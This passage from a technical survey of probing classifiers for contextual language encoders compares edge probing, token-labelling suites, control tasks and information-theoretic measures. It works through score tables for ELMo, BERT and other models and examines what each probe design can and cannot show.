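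The method needs no knowledge of a tokeniser's rules, so it works for any encoder. Since the new span contains both "pinea" and "pples", attention pooling combines them, and the researcher doesn't have to choose one piece to represent the word. However, one wrong link to a distant token would stretch the span over everything in between.

### The encoders and their scores

Tenney and colleagues probed four kinds of encoder that were new at the time. CoVe is the encoder of an English–German translation system, and ELMo is a language model trained mainly on news. Both have two layers of recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word in both directions. The first GPT is a 12-layer, left-to-right transformer trained on books. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and the study included both its 12-layer version (BERT-base) and its 24-layer version (BERT-large).

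For each encoder they also trained a lexical baseline, which is the same probe on context-free word vectors. For ELMo, GPT and BERT, these vectors came from the encoder's lowest layer, and for CoVe they were the GloVe vectors it is built on. The table gives F1 scores, using the "mix" version for GPT and BERT.

| Task | CoVe | ELMo lexical | ELMo | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large lexical | BERT-large |
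|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | 94.0 | 90.4 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 81.6 | 69.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 83.6 | 80.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 95.1 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | 90.3 | 92.0 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | 80.4 | 74.1 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 79.2 | 75.3 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 90.2 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
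| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 77.1 | 80.1 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 86.1 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 80.2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Hard pronouns (Winograd) | 54.3 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Relations | 60.6 | 55.7 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 56.2 | 82.4 |
| Average | 78.1 | 75.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 75.2 | 87.3 |

Probes can predict many labels from the words alone. BERT-large's lexical baseline scores 88.1 on part of speech and 91.8 on entities, so context can add little on those tasks. CoVe even scores below ELMo's lexical baseline on entities and both proto-role datasets. A score of 90 on entities therefore doesn't by itself show that an encoder uses context.

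Most differences in the table are larger than the statistical noise, which Tenney and colleagues put at half a point or less for most tasks and about one point for proto-roles. The exception is the hard pronoun task, where half of the pairs are positive and most encoders score only a little above 50. BERT-large's 61.4 is an average of five runs, some in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s, with a margin of about six points either way, so its lead over BERT-base may be partly luck.

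Scores also depended on how the layers were combined. BERT-large averaged 87.3 with all layers, but 84.2 with only the top layer and word embedding. On constituents, it was slightly ahead of BERT-base when all layers were used, but behind it, at 80.1 to 83.7, with only the top layer and word embedding. Tenney and colleagues concluded that the most relevant information is in the middle layers, and some of them later studied BERT layer by layer.

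The difference between ELMo and GPT could have come from their training text, since the probing data contain a lot of news and GPT was trained on books. A copy of GPT trained on ELMo's news corpus to test this scored only 0.15 points higher on average than the original.

### Random weights, nearby words and distance

A lexical baseline removes all context at once. Tenney and colleagues made two further comparisons on ELMo to find where the benefit of context comes from.

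In the first, they kept ELMo's trained word layer and replaced all weights above it with random orthonormal matrices. Such a matrix can rotate a vector but not stretch it, so information passes through the network without any learned processing. The random network still mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, and it clearly outscored the lexical baseline. The learned weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's improvement over that baseline, which leaves up to 30% for the architecture alone.

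The second comparison added a small window of context to the lexical baseline by replacing the projection at the start of the probe with a convolutional layer, which combines the vectors of adjacent tokens. With one neighbouring word on each side, the probe closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, averaged over tasks, and with two it closed 79%. The wider window matched ELMo on constituents and captured 80% to 90% of its performance on word class, dependencies and core semantic roles such as agent and patient. It fell further short on coreference, proto-roles and the other semantic roles, such as cause and purpose.

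This comparison shows that nearby words are enough to solve most of these tasks, but it doesn't show that ELMo solves them the same way. The convolutional layer learned from each task's labels, whereas ELMo's layers had learned only to predict words.

To test more directly whether ELMo encodes long-range structure, Tenney and colleagues sorted the dependency results by the number of tokens between a word and the word it depends on. ELMo scored only 7 points lower on words with eight tokens between them than on adjacent words. The scores of the window probes and the random network fell rapidly as the distance grew. ELMo's trained layers therefore carry some information about sentence structure across distances that a two-word window can't cover.

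### The conclusion about syntax and semantics

Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual vectors improve on word vectors mainly in syntactic tasks, which suggests that they encode syntax more than higher-level meaning. ELMo fits this description well. It gained 15.4 points over its lexical baseline on constituents and 13.6 on dependencies, but 8.7 on coreference, 4.7 and 1.0 on the two proto-role datasets, and nothing on the hard pronouns. The same contrast appears within the semantic role task, where ELMo gained 19.0 points on core roles, which are closely tied to subject and object, and 8.8 on the others.

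ELMo's 22.1-point gain on relations seems a weak counterexample, even though the task is supposed to require semantic reasoning. Tenney and colleagues suspected that single words often reveal the answer, as "caused" does in the burst example. Giving the lexical baseline an unordered list of the words in the sentence was enough to provide more than 70% of the improvement.

The revised version of the paper added BERT, which fits the conclusion less well. BERT-large gained 15.7 points over its own lexical baseline on coreference and 15.2 on dependencies. The remaining contrast comes mainly from the proto-roles, where it gained 6.2 and 2.5 points, and from the noisy pronoun data. Gains in points also depend on how much room for improvement the baseline leaves, and the ranking of tasks changes when gains are measured as the share of errors removed.

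### How researchers have used the suite since

Some later teams have used edge probing as a routine test of new encoders. Samuel and colleagues used five of the tasks (word class, dependencies, semantic roles, entities and coreference) to evaluate LTG-BERT, a model the size of BERT-base but trained on 100 million words instead of about 3 billion. Their own run of BERT-base averaged 93.8, closely replicating the 93.9 from 2019. LTG-BERT averaged 95.3, and a randomly initialised model averaged 73.1.

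However, the average edge-probing score differs little between trained encoders. When Samuel and colleagues cut LTG-BERT's training to a quarter of the steps, its average fell only from 95.3 to 95.0, while its accuracy on HANS, an inference test designed to expose reliance on superficial shortcuts, fell from 64.4% to 58.6%.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues had a similar problem when they used the suite to study fine-tuning for question answering. Fine-tuning BERT-base on SQuAD barely changed its probing scores, and its coreference score stayed at 81.2. They then tried Quoref, a dataset of questions meant to require coreference. The question-answering model scored 10.2 with a frozen encoder and 69.5 with a fine-tuned one, but the two encoders scored 81.7 and 83.1 on the coreference probe.

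They traced this to the surplus of negative pairs. Their best fine-tuned encoder was 13.3 points more accurate than the original BERT on positive pairs and 1.2 points less accurate on negative ones. Their overall metric seems to have counted both labels, which hid most of the gain. The positive-label score that jiant prescribes would probably have shown the improvement more clearly.

Toshniwal and colleagues varied the probe itself, comparing attention pooling with five alternatives on eight encoders. With frozen encoders, the choice of pooling mattered more than the choice of encoder. On constituents, plain averaging scored more than 10 points below the best method, but the gap shrank to less than half a point when they fine-tuned the encoders. Taking the highest value in each dimension was the most reliable method across tasks. They also got clearly better scores with a higher learning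 rate than Tenney and colleagues had used, so the 2019 figures probably understate what this kind of probe can extract.

The suite was still in use in 2025, when *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues) applied all eight task types to BERT-base, the encoder of T5-base, and a version of Llama-3-8B adapted to use context on both sides of a word. Their average scores were 62.9, 58.7 and 58.8, respectively. BERT-base scored 26.2 on semantic roles, compared with 91.3 in 2019. The encoder was the same, but Zhou and colleagues used only the first token of each span and the final layer, had 138 role labels instead of 66, and reported macro-F1, in which a rare label counts as much as a common one.

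Zhou and colleagues mainly asked whether information about sentence structure from a parser improves the vectors. They inserted either a graph network, which passes information along the parser's dependency links, or a plain two-layer network without such links between BERT and the probe. The graph network raised the average by 3.7 points and the plain network by 4.5. They interpret this as an improvement to the encoder's vectors, but the gain could equally come from having a larger probe, because the inserted layers learn from the probing labels.

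In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to literary parallels in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the probe receives a phrase from a sermon by Augustine and ranks other phrases from the same sermon by how closely they mirror it in form and meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, a probe on the smallest model scored 0.93, while prompting that model for a ranking scored only 0.18. A baseline that used only the distance between the phrases scored 0.98, because parallel phrases usually stand close together. McGovern and colleagues removed this clue from the prompts by shuffling the candidates. The probe may therefore have scored higher because it could use distance, rather than because the model has knowledge of rhetoric that it can't express when prompted.

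## Probing with one label on every token

In token labelling, the probe receives one contextual vector and predicts one label for it. This design is older and simpler than edge probing, in which the researcher picks out the words to be labelled, often two at a time. Liu, Gardner and colleagues used token labelling for most of the tasks in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), which appeared in the same year as edge probing. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues later used it for all nine of their tasks, including some whose original annotation doesn't concern single words.

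### The suite of Liu and colleagues

The suite has seventeen English tasks in three groups.

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Token labelling | word class; CCG supertags; the phrase directly above a word in the parse tree, and the phrases two and three steps up; semantic tags; senses of prepositions; event factuality |
| Segmentation | short phrases (chunks); entities; grammatical errors; conjuncts |
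| Pairs of words | whether a syntactic dependency links them, and which one; the same two questions for semantic dependencies; coreference |

A CCG supertag is a detailed word class that records what a word combines with. The tag for "sold", for example, records a subject on the left and an object on the right. Event factuality is whether an event happened. "Jo didn't remember to leave" implies that Jo stayed, while "Jo didn't remember leaving" doesn't. The probe predicts factuality as a number between −3 and 3 at the event word.

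The segmentation tasks are also token labelling tasks. In "the Bank of Finland raised rates", "Bank" is labelled as the beginning of an organisation, "of" and "Finland" as inside it, and the other words as outside any name. The probe labels each word from its own vector, without access to its neighbours' labels.

For a pair of words, the probe receives the two vectors and their element-by-element product. Liu and colleagues balanced the yes-or-no tasks, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. To make the "no" examples, they replaced the head of each real dependency (the word the other one depends on) with a random word from the same sentence, and the earlier word of each coreferent pair with one from a different coreference chain.

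All probes are linear. Liu and colleagues trained a separate one on each layer of six encoders. When a word was split into several subwords, they used the vector of the last one. The table gives some scores for the best layer of the original ELMo and of BERT-large. GloVe is the context-free baseline. The last column gives the score of the best earlier system built for each task without pretrained contextual vectors.

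| Task | GloVe | ELMo | BERT-large | Earlier systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCG supertags | 71.6 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| Word class (English Web Treebank) | 83.9 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Semantic tags | 80.9 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Role marked by a preposition | 40.8 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 66.9 |
| Event factuality (correlation × 100) | 49.7 | 73.2 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| Phrase three steps up | 41.2 | 67.5 | 67.9 | – |
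| Chunks | 62.3 | 90.0 | 93.6 | 95.8 |
| Entities | 53.2 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 91.4 |
| Grammatical errors | 14.9 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 39.8 |
| Conjuncts | 10.5 | 38.7 | 47.8 | – |
| Dependencies: linked or not (English Web Treebank) | 73.9 | 86.5 | 87.5 | – |
| Dependencies: which relation (English Web Treebank) | 72.7 | 93.0 | 93.9 | – |
| Coreference | 73.0 | 72.9 | 81.1 | – |

On several tasks, a linear probe on frozen vectors came close to systems built for each task alone, and it beat them on prepositions and grammatical errors. It did much worse on conjuncts, the parts joined by a word such as "and". In "Nokia sold the factory in Espoo and the warehouse", the vector at "Espoo" would have to encode that the word belongs to the first conjunct.

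To find out why some scores were low, Liu and colleagues tried two larger probes on ELMo, with similar numbers of weights. One has a hidden layer but still receives a single vector. The other is a small recurrent network that also uses the vectors of the preceding words. On grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.4, the one with a hidden layer 47.5 and the recurrent one 48.9. Most of the extra information was therefore in the single vector, but a linear probe couldn't use it. For the phrase three steps up, the scores were 67.5, 78.8 and 85.0, so the preceding words' vectors helped too.

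Liu and colleagues conclude from the second pattern that ELMo doesn't capture the information needed, and that the recurrent probe learned it from the labels. ELMo may instead encode some of this information at the positions of other words. A probe that receives one vector at a time can't distinguish these explanations, which is a limitation of token labelling in general.

Coreference was the other weak point. Both of ELMo's contextual layers scored below GloVe, at 71.3 and 68.5; the 72.9 in the table comes from its context-free layer. Liu and colleagues took this, together with the entity scores, as evidence that contextual vectors capture little transferable information about entities and coreference. BERT-large gained more in edge probing, where it scored 15.7 points above its own lexical baseline, compared with 8 points above GloVe here. The difference could come from the edge probe's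 hidden layer, its pooling of all the words in each mention, or Tenney and colleagues' use of F1 on unbalanced pairs instead of accuracy on balanced ones.

### Nine annotations as token labels

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues dropped the pairs altogether. As in the "mix" version of edge probing, their probe takes a learned weighted average of a token's vectors over all layers. It multiplies this average, h′, by a matrix θ with one column per label:

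scores = θᵀh′

With vectors of 768 numbers, θ has 39,168 entries for the 51 word classes and 1,536 for the two coreference labels. Since every matrix applies to the same kind of vector, the researchers can compare the directions that different tasks use. A probe that takes two vectors for some tasks and one for others would make this comparison much harder.

The price is that every annotation has to become one label per token.

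| Task | Label on each token | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word class | class of the word | *factory*: noun |
| Semantic tags | kind of meaning the word contributes | *these*: close by; *that*: further away |
| Entities | beginning, inside or outside, with the type of name | *Bank* in *Bank of Finland*: beginning of an organisation |
| Dependencies | relation to the head | *Nokia* in *Nokia sold the factory*: subject |
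| Coreference | inside or outside a mention that corefers within the sentence | *Nokia* and *it*: inside; *sold*: outside |
| Question answering | inside or outside the answer | *2010* for a question about the year: inside |
| Topic | topic of the whole message | every token: motorcycles |
| Sentiment | sentiment of the whole text | every token: positive |
| Inference | relation between the two sentences | every token of both: entailment |

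Word class and semantic tags lose no information when every token gets one label, because annotators assigned them to single words. Semantic tags are harder to predict, since they divide some word classes by function. For example, a comma gets one tag when it joins items and another when it introduces an apposition, as in "Espoo, a city near Helsinki". For a probe to distinguish these uses, the vector at the comma has to contain information about the surrounding phrases.

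### Repeating labels over subwords

Each subword gets the label of its word. If a tokeniser splits "pineapples" into "pinea" and "pples", the probe has to classify both pieces as plural nouns. A word therefore counts once for each of its pieces. If one word in an eight-word sentence has three pieces and the others are whole, the probe classifies ten tokens. Misclassifying that word can produce up to three errors in ten, whereas a word-level score would count one error in eight. Rare names tend to have the most pieces, so they get extra weight. Probes on two encoders with different tokenisers also classify different tokens, even on the same text.

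Repeating the label also causes a problem in left-to-right encoders, because the vector at "pinea" can't contain anything from "pples" and so can't show whether the word is plural. Using the last subword, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids this because the encoder has processed the whole word by then. Edge probing avoids it by pooling all the pieces.

Repeating a word's label on each of its pieces changes what entity labels mean. If the tokenizer splits "Nokia" into "no" and "kia", both pieces carry the label for the beginning of an organisation. In the usual scheme, two beginnings in a row mean two separate names. This doesn't affect a score that counts pieces one by one, but a researcher who wanted to recover the names would also need to know where the words begin.

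### Entities

The beginning and inside labels preserve the entity annotation at the level of whole words, as long as names don't overlap. The beginning label is needed to separate adjacent names of the same type. In "Anna showed Maria Tom's letter", both "Maria" and "Tom" begin a person's name. With only inside and outside labels, they would look like one person called Maria Tom.

"Finland" in "Bank of Finland" is a harder case. On its own the word names a country, but here its correct label is "inside an organisation". The vector at "Finland" must therefore contain information from "Bank". In edge probing, the probe receives the vectors of all three words and can take the answer from "Bank" directly.

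The token probe also has to recognise that ordinary words aren't names, whereas the edge probe receives only spans that are names. The token probe's task is therefore closer to entity recognition, but it is scored differently. If the probe wrongly labels "Finland" as a country but labels the other two words of the name correctly, it gets two of three words right. The usual score for entity recognition would count the whole name as an error.

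### Dependencies without heads

The nine-task suite labels each word with its relation to its head but doesn't record which word is the head. In "The factory Nokia sold closed", "factory" is the subject of "closed" and "Nokia" is the subject of "sold". If an encoder mixed up the two verbs, so that the factory did the selling, both nouns would still be subjects and the probe could still label them correctly. A correct "subject" label therefore doesn't show that the encoder linked the noun to the right verb, or to any particular verb. Since English subjects usually come before their verbs, word order alone would often be enough to predict the label.

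Some ambiguities don't show up in the labels. In "the owner of the factory in Espoo", either the owner or the factory may be in Espoo. "Espoo" depends on a different noun in each reading, but its relation is "nominal modifier" in both. Edge probing doesn't test this choice either, because the probe receives the correct head and only has to name the relation. Liu and colleagues' linked-or-not task could test it by pairing "Espoo" with the wrong noun, but they drew their wrong heads at random, so many of their negative examples would be easier than this one.

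In other cases, the token version is harder. "She saw the man with the telescope" is ambiguous too, but Universal Dependencies uses different relations for the two readings. If she used the telescope, the word is an oblique, a phrase that modifies a verb. If the man had it, it is a nominal modifier. A token probe can label "telescope" correctly only if the word's vector reflects the intended reading or the probe guesses right. An edge probe is given the head, either "saw" or "man", which already resolves the ambiguity, so it can choose the relation by recognising whether the head is a verb or a noun.

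The edge-probing score measures how well a probe can name a dependency relation when it has both words, while the token-labelling score measures how much of a word's grammatical function its own vector contains, so neither is a stricter version of the other. The token-labelling score is better evidence that the encoder rather than the probe combined the two words, but neither score shows that the encoder represents the whole tree.

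### Coreference without links

The recasting of coreference removes more. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues selected OntoNotes sentences that contain coreference within the sentence, labelled every token in a coreferring mention as inside, and labelled all other tokens as outside. With one chain, as in the Nokia example, a reader can work out the link from the labels, because "Nokia" and "it" are the only mentions marked. With two chains this is no longer possible. Consider two sentences that differ in one verb:

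- "Nokia sued the supplier after it damaged its factory."
- "Nokia compensated the supplier after it damaged its factory."

The most natural reading of the first sentence is that the supplier damaged Nokia's factory, so "it" refers to the supplier and "its" to Nokia. In the second, Nokia damaged the supplier's factory, so the references are reversed. The token labels are the same for both sentences because "Nokia", "the supplier", "it" and "its" are inside a coreferring mention and every other word is outside. Edge probing would distinguish the two sentences because the pair "Nokia" and "it" is labeled false in the first and true in the second.

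The token task instead tests whether the probe can recognise words that take part in coreference. Pronouns are an obvious clue, especially since the researchers selected sentences that contain coreference. Even with a randomly initialised encoder, the probe reached a macro-F1 above 60 on the development data. Labelling every token as outside would give less than 50, because the F1 for the inside label would be zero. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suspect that the probe memorises word embeddings with the random encoder, which is plausible because "it" and "she" are so often inside.

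An encoder could do well on one coreference task and badly on the other. If it marked every name and pronoun as a likely mention but had no information about which ones belong together, a token probe could score well, while an edge probe would have to guess from the words. If instead the vector at each mention contained a code for the thing it refers to, with "Nokia" and "it" sharing a code, an edge probe with enough capacity could compare the codes and classify every pair correctly. A token probe would receive only one code at a time, which would not show whether another mention in the sentence has the same one.

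The two scores share a name and a corpus, but one measures linking and the other detection. The table shows the versions of both tasks.

| Task | What the probe receives | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies in the nine-task suite | one word | its relation to an unnamed head |
| Dependencies in edge probing | a word and its correct head | the relation between them |
| Linked or not (Liu and colleagues) | a word and either its head or a random word | whether the second word is the head |
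| Coreference in the nine-task suite | one word | whether it is in a mention that corefers within the sentence |
| Coreference in edge probing | two complete mentions | whether they refer to the same thing |
| Coreference (Liu and colleagues) | one word from each of two mentions | whether they refer to the same thing |

### Labels that belong to a whole text

Topic and sentiment have no word-level annotation to convert, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues give every subword the label of the whole text. As precedent, they cite a study of recurrent language models, *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, in which Saphra and Lopez (2018) labelled every word of a Wikipedia article with the article's name. In their example, an article about pets contains the sentence "These cats live in that house", and "in" and "that" are labelled "pets", as is "cats".

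Such labels are hard to predict even for a model built for the purpose. Saphra and Lopez trained a recurrent network to predict which of 100 long articles each word came from, and it was right for 37% of words. A network of the same design reached 93% on 17 word classes. When they shuffled the article labels at random, accuracy was 5%, so the network trained on the real labels had learned something about topics. But a word such as "in" near the start of a passage offers little evidence about which article it comes from. A low score on a repeated label may therefore reflect the difficulty of the label more than the quality of the encoder.

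Repeating a sentence's sentiment label on every token tests whether the encoder represents the overall sentiment at every position. In "The acting is superb, but the plot is a mess", the overall label would probably be negative, so "superb" is labeled negative too. An encoder whose vector at "superb" represented only the praise would lose a point there, even though that is a reasonable description of the word.

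Müller-Eberstein and colleagues say they chose this design to find information that is "consistent across all contextualized embeddings within a sequence". The score can therefore miss information that is present at only one token. Suppose an encoder represents the sentiment of a ten-token sentence perfectly at the last token and not at all at the others. A probe would be right at the last token and at about half of the other nine, for an accuracy of 55%. A probe on the last vector alone would reach 100%. When the same researchers fine-tuned their encoders for these tasks, they used a single vector, at the marker that opens the input. Their probing and fine-tuning scores for sentiment therefore differ in which vectors are classified as well as in the training.

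Longer texts also count for more in the topic score, because each subword is a separate decision. A message of 400 subwords counts as much as 40 messages of ten subwords. Edge probing has no counterpart to these tasks, so the closest comparison is with the earlier studies that probed one vector per sentence.

Question answering fits the token format better. The input is a question, a separator and a Wikipedia passage, with the answer's tokens labeled "inside" and all others "outside". These labels preserve the answer exactly, and predicting them requires the encoder to combine the two texts. In "Nokia sold the factory to a rival in 2010", the answer to "Who bought the factory?" is "a rival", and the answer to "When did Nokia sell it?" is "2010". Since the passage is the same, a probe can label it correctly for both questions only if the question has influenced the passage vectors. Müller-Eberstein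 and colleagues report results mostly around the random baseline of 50%, and attribute them to the limits of a linear probe.

### Inference in a left-to-right encoder

In the inference task, the premise comes first, followed by a separator and the hypothesis. Every token in both sentences carries the pair's label. The encoder's reading direction determines whether a perfect score is possible.

In a left-to-right encoder, the vectors of the premise can't contain information about the hypothesis, because the hypothesis comes later. This is a serious problem with the Stanford data, where each caption has a hypothesis for every label. If all three pairs are in the data, the same premise occurs once each with "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and its vectors are identical each time. The probe must therefore give each premise token the same label in all three pairs, and that label is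 right in exactly one of them. A larger probe, a better layer or more training data would not change this.

Let the premise have m tokens and each hypothesis n tokens. Even if the probe labels every hypothesis token correctly, its accuracy can't exceed

(m/3 + n) / (m + n)

If we assume a 14-token caption as the premise and a short 8-token reply as the hypothesis, token accuracy is (4.67 + 8) / 22, or about 58%. Macro-F1 is the same if the probe's guesses on premise tokens are spread evenly over the three labels.

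The real limit is lower, because the first words of a hypothesis rarely settle the matter. Take the premise "A woman is playing a violin on a street corner" and these hypotheses:

1. "A person is making music" (entailment)
2. "The woman is a professional musician" (neutral)
3. "The woman is asleep" (contradiction)

Counting whole words and ignoring punctuation, the premise has ten tokens and occurs three times, so the probe can label at most ten of these 30 tokens correctly. The hypotheses have 15 tokens in total. The second and third both begin with "The woman is", and up to that point their vectors are identical too. The probe can label these three words correctly in only one of the two hypotheses, so it can get at most 12 of the 15 tokens right. The best possible result for this group is therefore 22 of 45, or 49%, whereas the formula gives 56%. Even 49% would require the probe to identify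 the first hypothesis as an entailment from the word "A".

A bidirectional encoder such as BERT has no such ceiling. Self-attention can carry information from the hypothesis back to every word of the premise, so the vector at "violin" can differ between the three pairs, and the probe could label all 45 tokens correctly. An accuracy of 49% would be close to perfect for a left-to-right encoder but poor for a bidirectional one, so comparing the two on this task would mostly measure the direction in which they process text.

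Reversing the order of the sentences would reduce the problem but not remove it. With the hypothesis first, the probe could label all 14 premise tokens correctly. It would label the 8 hypothesis tokens correctly a third of the time if the hypothesis alone held no clues to the label, for a total accuracy of about 76%. (The crowd workers' wording does contain some clues.) A fairer test for left-to-right encoders would use only the vector at the last token, where information from both sentences is available, but it would no longer put one label on every token.

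### Seven of the tasks on Pythia

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the suite to left-to-right encoders. They studied 50 training runs of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with ten runs for each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. They used seven of the nine tasks and omitted inference and question answering. They don't give a reason.

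Reading direction also affects the tasks that were kept. "Nokia sold the car" and "Nokia sold the car factory" are identical up to "car", so a left-to-right encoder produces the same vector for "car" in both. The word is the object of "sold" in the first sentence and part of a compound in the second, so the probe has to mislabel at least one of them.

Coreference has the same difficulty with first mentions. "Nokia" is inside a coreferring mention in "Nokia sold the factory because it needed money", but outside one in "Nokia sold the factory because it needed maintenance", where "the factory" is inside instead. A left-to-right encoder produces the same vectors for the first four words of both sentences, so the probe must give "Nokia" the same label in both. This matters less in edge probing because the probe also receives the vector of the later mention, which can contain information about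 the earlier one. This may partly explain why the first GPT, which also reads left to right, came within four points of BERT-base on coreference in edge probing.

van der Wal and colleagues describe the coreference data as a common test of whether models can resolve pronouns and references to named entities. That is true of the OntoNotes annotation. With the inside and outside labels of the nine-task suite, however, a model can score well without linking a single pronoun to its antecedent.

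## What a high probe score does and does not show

Suppose a probe labels 97% of the words in a test set correctly. All that follows directly is that one classifier can predict one set of labels from one set of vectors. Researchers usually want to conclude more, namely that the model represents a level of language and uses it. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The score is higher than the words alone would allow.
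2. The vectors supply the structure, and the probe didn't simply learn the task from its training labels.
3. The test items require the encoder, so a classifier can't get them right through a shortcut.
4. The model itself uses the information that the probe finds.

Each of these can fail while the score stays high.

### What the words alone give away

In edge probing, the lexical baseline came within nine points of BERT-large on word class and within five on entities. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, measured the same effect in bits. They estimated how uncertain a label remains after a classifier has seen a vector, using a multilingual version of BERT and treebanks in eleven languages. These are their estimates for English:

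| Remaining uncertainty in bits | No input | Word identity only | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Dependency relation, given the head | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

With no input, an English word's class is about as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely classes. fastText vectors, which are trained on large amounts of text but are the same for a word in every sentence, remove almost all of that uncertainty. BERT removes 0.16 bits more than fastText for word class and 0.55 bits more for dependencies.

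Pimentel and colleagues express these gains as 4.4% and 12.2% of the total uncertainty, and conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does. But fastText already removes most of that uncertainty without using context. BERT removes 41% of the remainder on word class and 55% on dependencies. The small percentages are good evidence that word class is a poor test of context, but weaker evidence that BERT adds little.

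In all the other languages, BERT improved on fastText for dependencies, by between 1.2% and 8.7% of the total uncertainty. For word class, it did no better than fastText in six of the eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about word class remained with BERT, compared with 0.23 with fastText. In principle BERT can't do worse than fastText, because a contextual vector also determines which word it belongs to. The probe had too little training data to extract everything the vectors contain.

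Subtracting a baseline's score can also hide information that only helps in combination with the word. Suppose a vector at "love" recorded only that the previous word is "to". On its own, it would leave many word classes open, and it would score worse than a baseline that identifies the word. Together, the two clues point to a verb. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give the baseline vector B to both of the probes they compare. One probe also receives the contextual vector φ(X), and the measure is the uncertainty it removes:

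H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, φ(X))

Since both probes already have the word, the contextual vector gets no credit for repeating it.

Trained encoders can also be compared with random ones, as Tenney and colleagues did. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe on its output reached 96.3% accuracy on word class, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, training that layer added almost nothing. But the two probes may have reached their scores in different ways, and Hewitt and Liang devised a test for this.

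### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe has thousands of labelled sentences to learn from. If "factory" is a noun in all of them, and the vector shows which word it belongs to, the probe can memorise the pair. A control task measures how well it can do this. The researcher draws one random label for each word type and keeps it in every sentence:

| Word | Real label in "They run the factory" | Real label in "The run lasted a week" | Control label in both |
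|---|---|---|---|
| *run* | verb | noun | determiner |
| *the* | determiner | determiner | noun |
| *factory* | noun | – | adverb |

The encoder had no reason to learn the control task's random labels, such as "adverb" for "factory", so the probe must identify each word and recall its label. For test words that never occurred in training, it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang made a similar control task for finding a word's head. It randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

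These are the results for ELMo's first layer on the Penn Treebank. In the head-finding task, "linear" means a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by combining their vectors through one matrix.

| Probe | Word class | Control | Selectivity | Head | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
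| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's text gives 16.7 as the bilinear probe's selectivity in this setting, but its table assigns that figure to a version with dropout.)

On word class, adding one hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the one with a hidden layer of 1,000 units has more than a million, so it has far more room to memorize a label for each word. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered control accuracy to 80.6% and left the real task at 97.2%. Training on fewer sentences also helped on word class. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it didn't help. At a rate of 0.4, control accuracy rose to 93.4%.

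In head finding, the larger probes remained competitive on the real task even after they were tuned for selectivity, and a probe with two hidden layers did best. Hewitt and Liang infer that some information about syntactic trees isn't available to a bilinear probe, so researchers who use only the simplest probe could miss it.

Selectivity also separates the encoders that looked alike:

| Vectors | Accuracy of a linear probe on word class | Selectivity |
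|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

Random labels are easiest to learn from the untrained network and hardest from the second layer, where control accuracy is 65.2%. Word identity is therefore harder to read from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe reaching 96.6% there must rely more on something the layer has computed, such as the word's part of speech in its sentence.

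Selectivity measures what a probe could memorise, which may differ from what it did memorise, so a selectivity of 4.5 doesn't mean that the encoder contributed only 4.5 points. Hewitt and Liang looked for more direct evidence in the probes' errors. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe did so much less often. They hypothesise that the larger probe combined two separate clues, "name" and "ends in -s", into a category that the encoder hadn't formed.

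### Objections to random labels

Pimentel and colleagues think the control task is too unlike language. In a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common label for unknown words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since learning a language includes learning thousands of words one by one. They also interpret the "Systems" errors differently, arguing that the larger probe misrepresents the encoder less often because it is more accurate overall.

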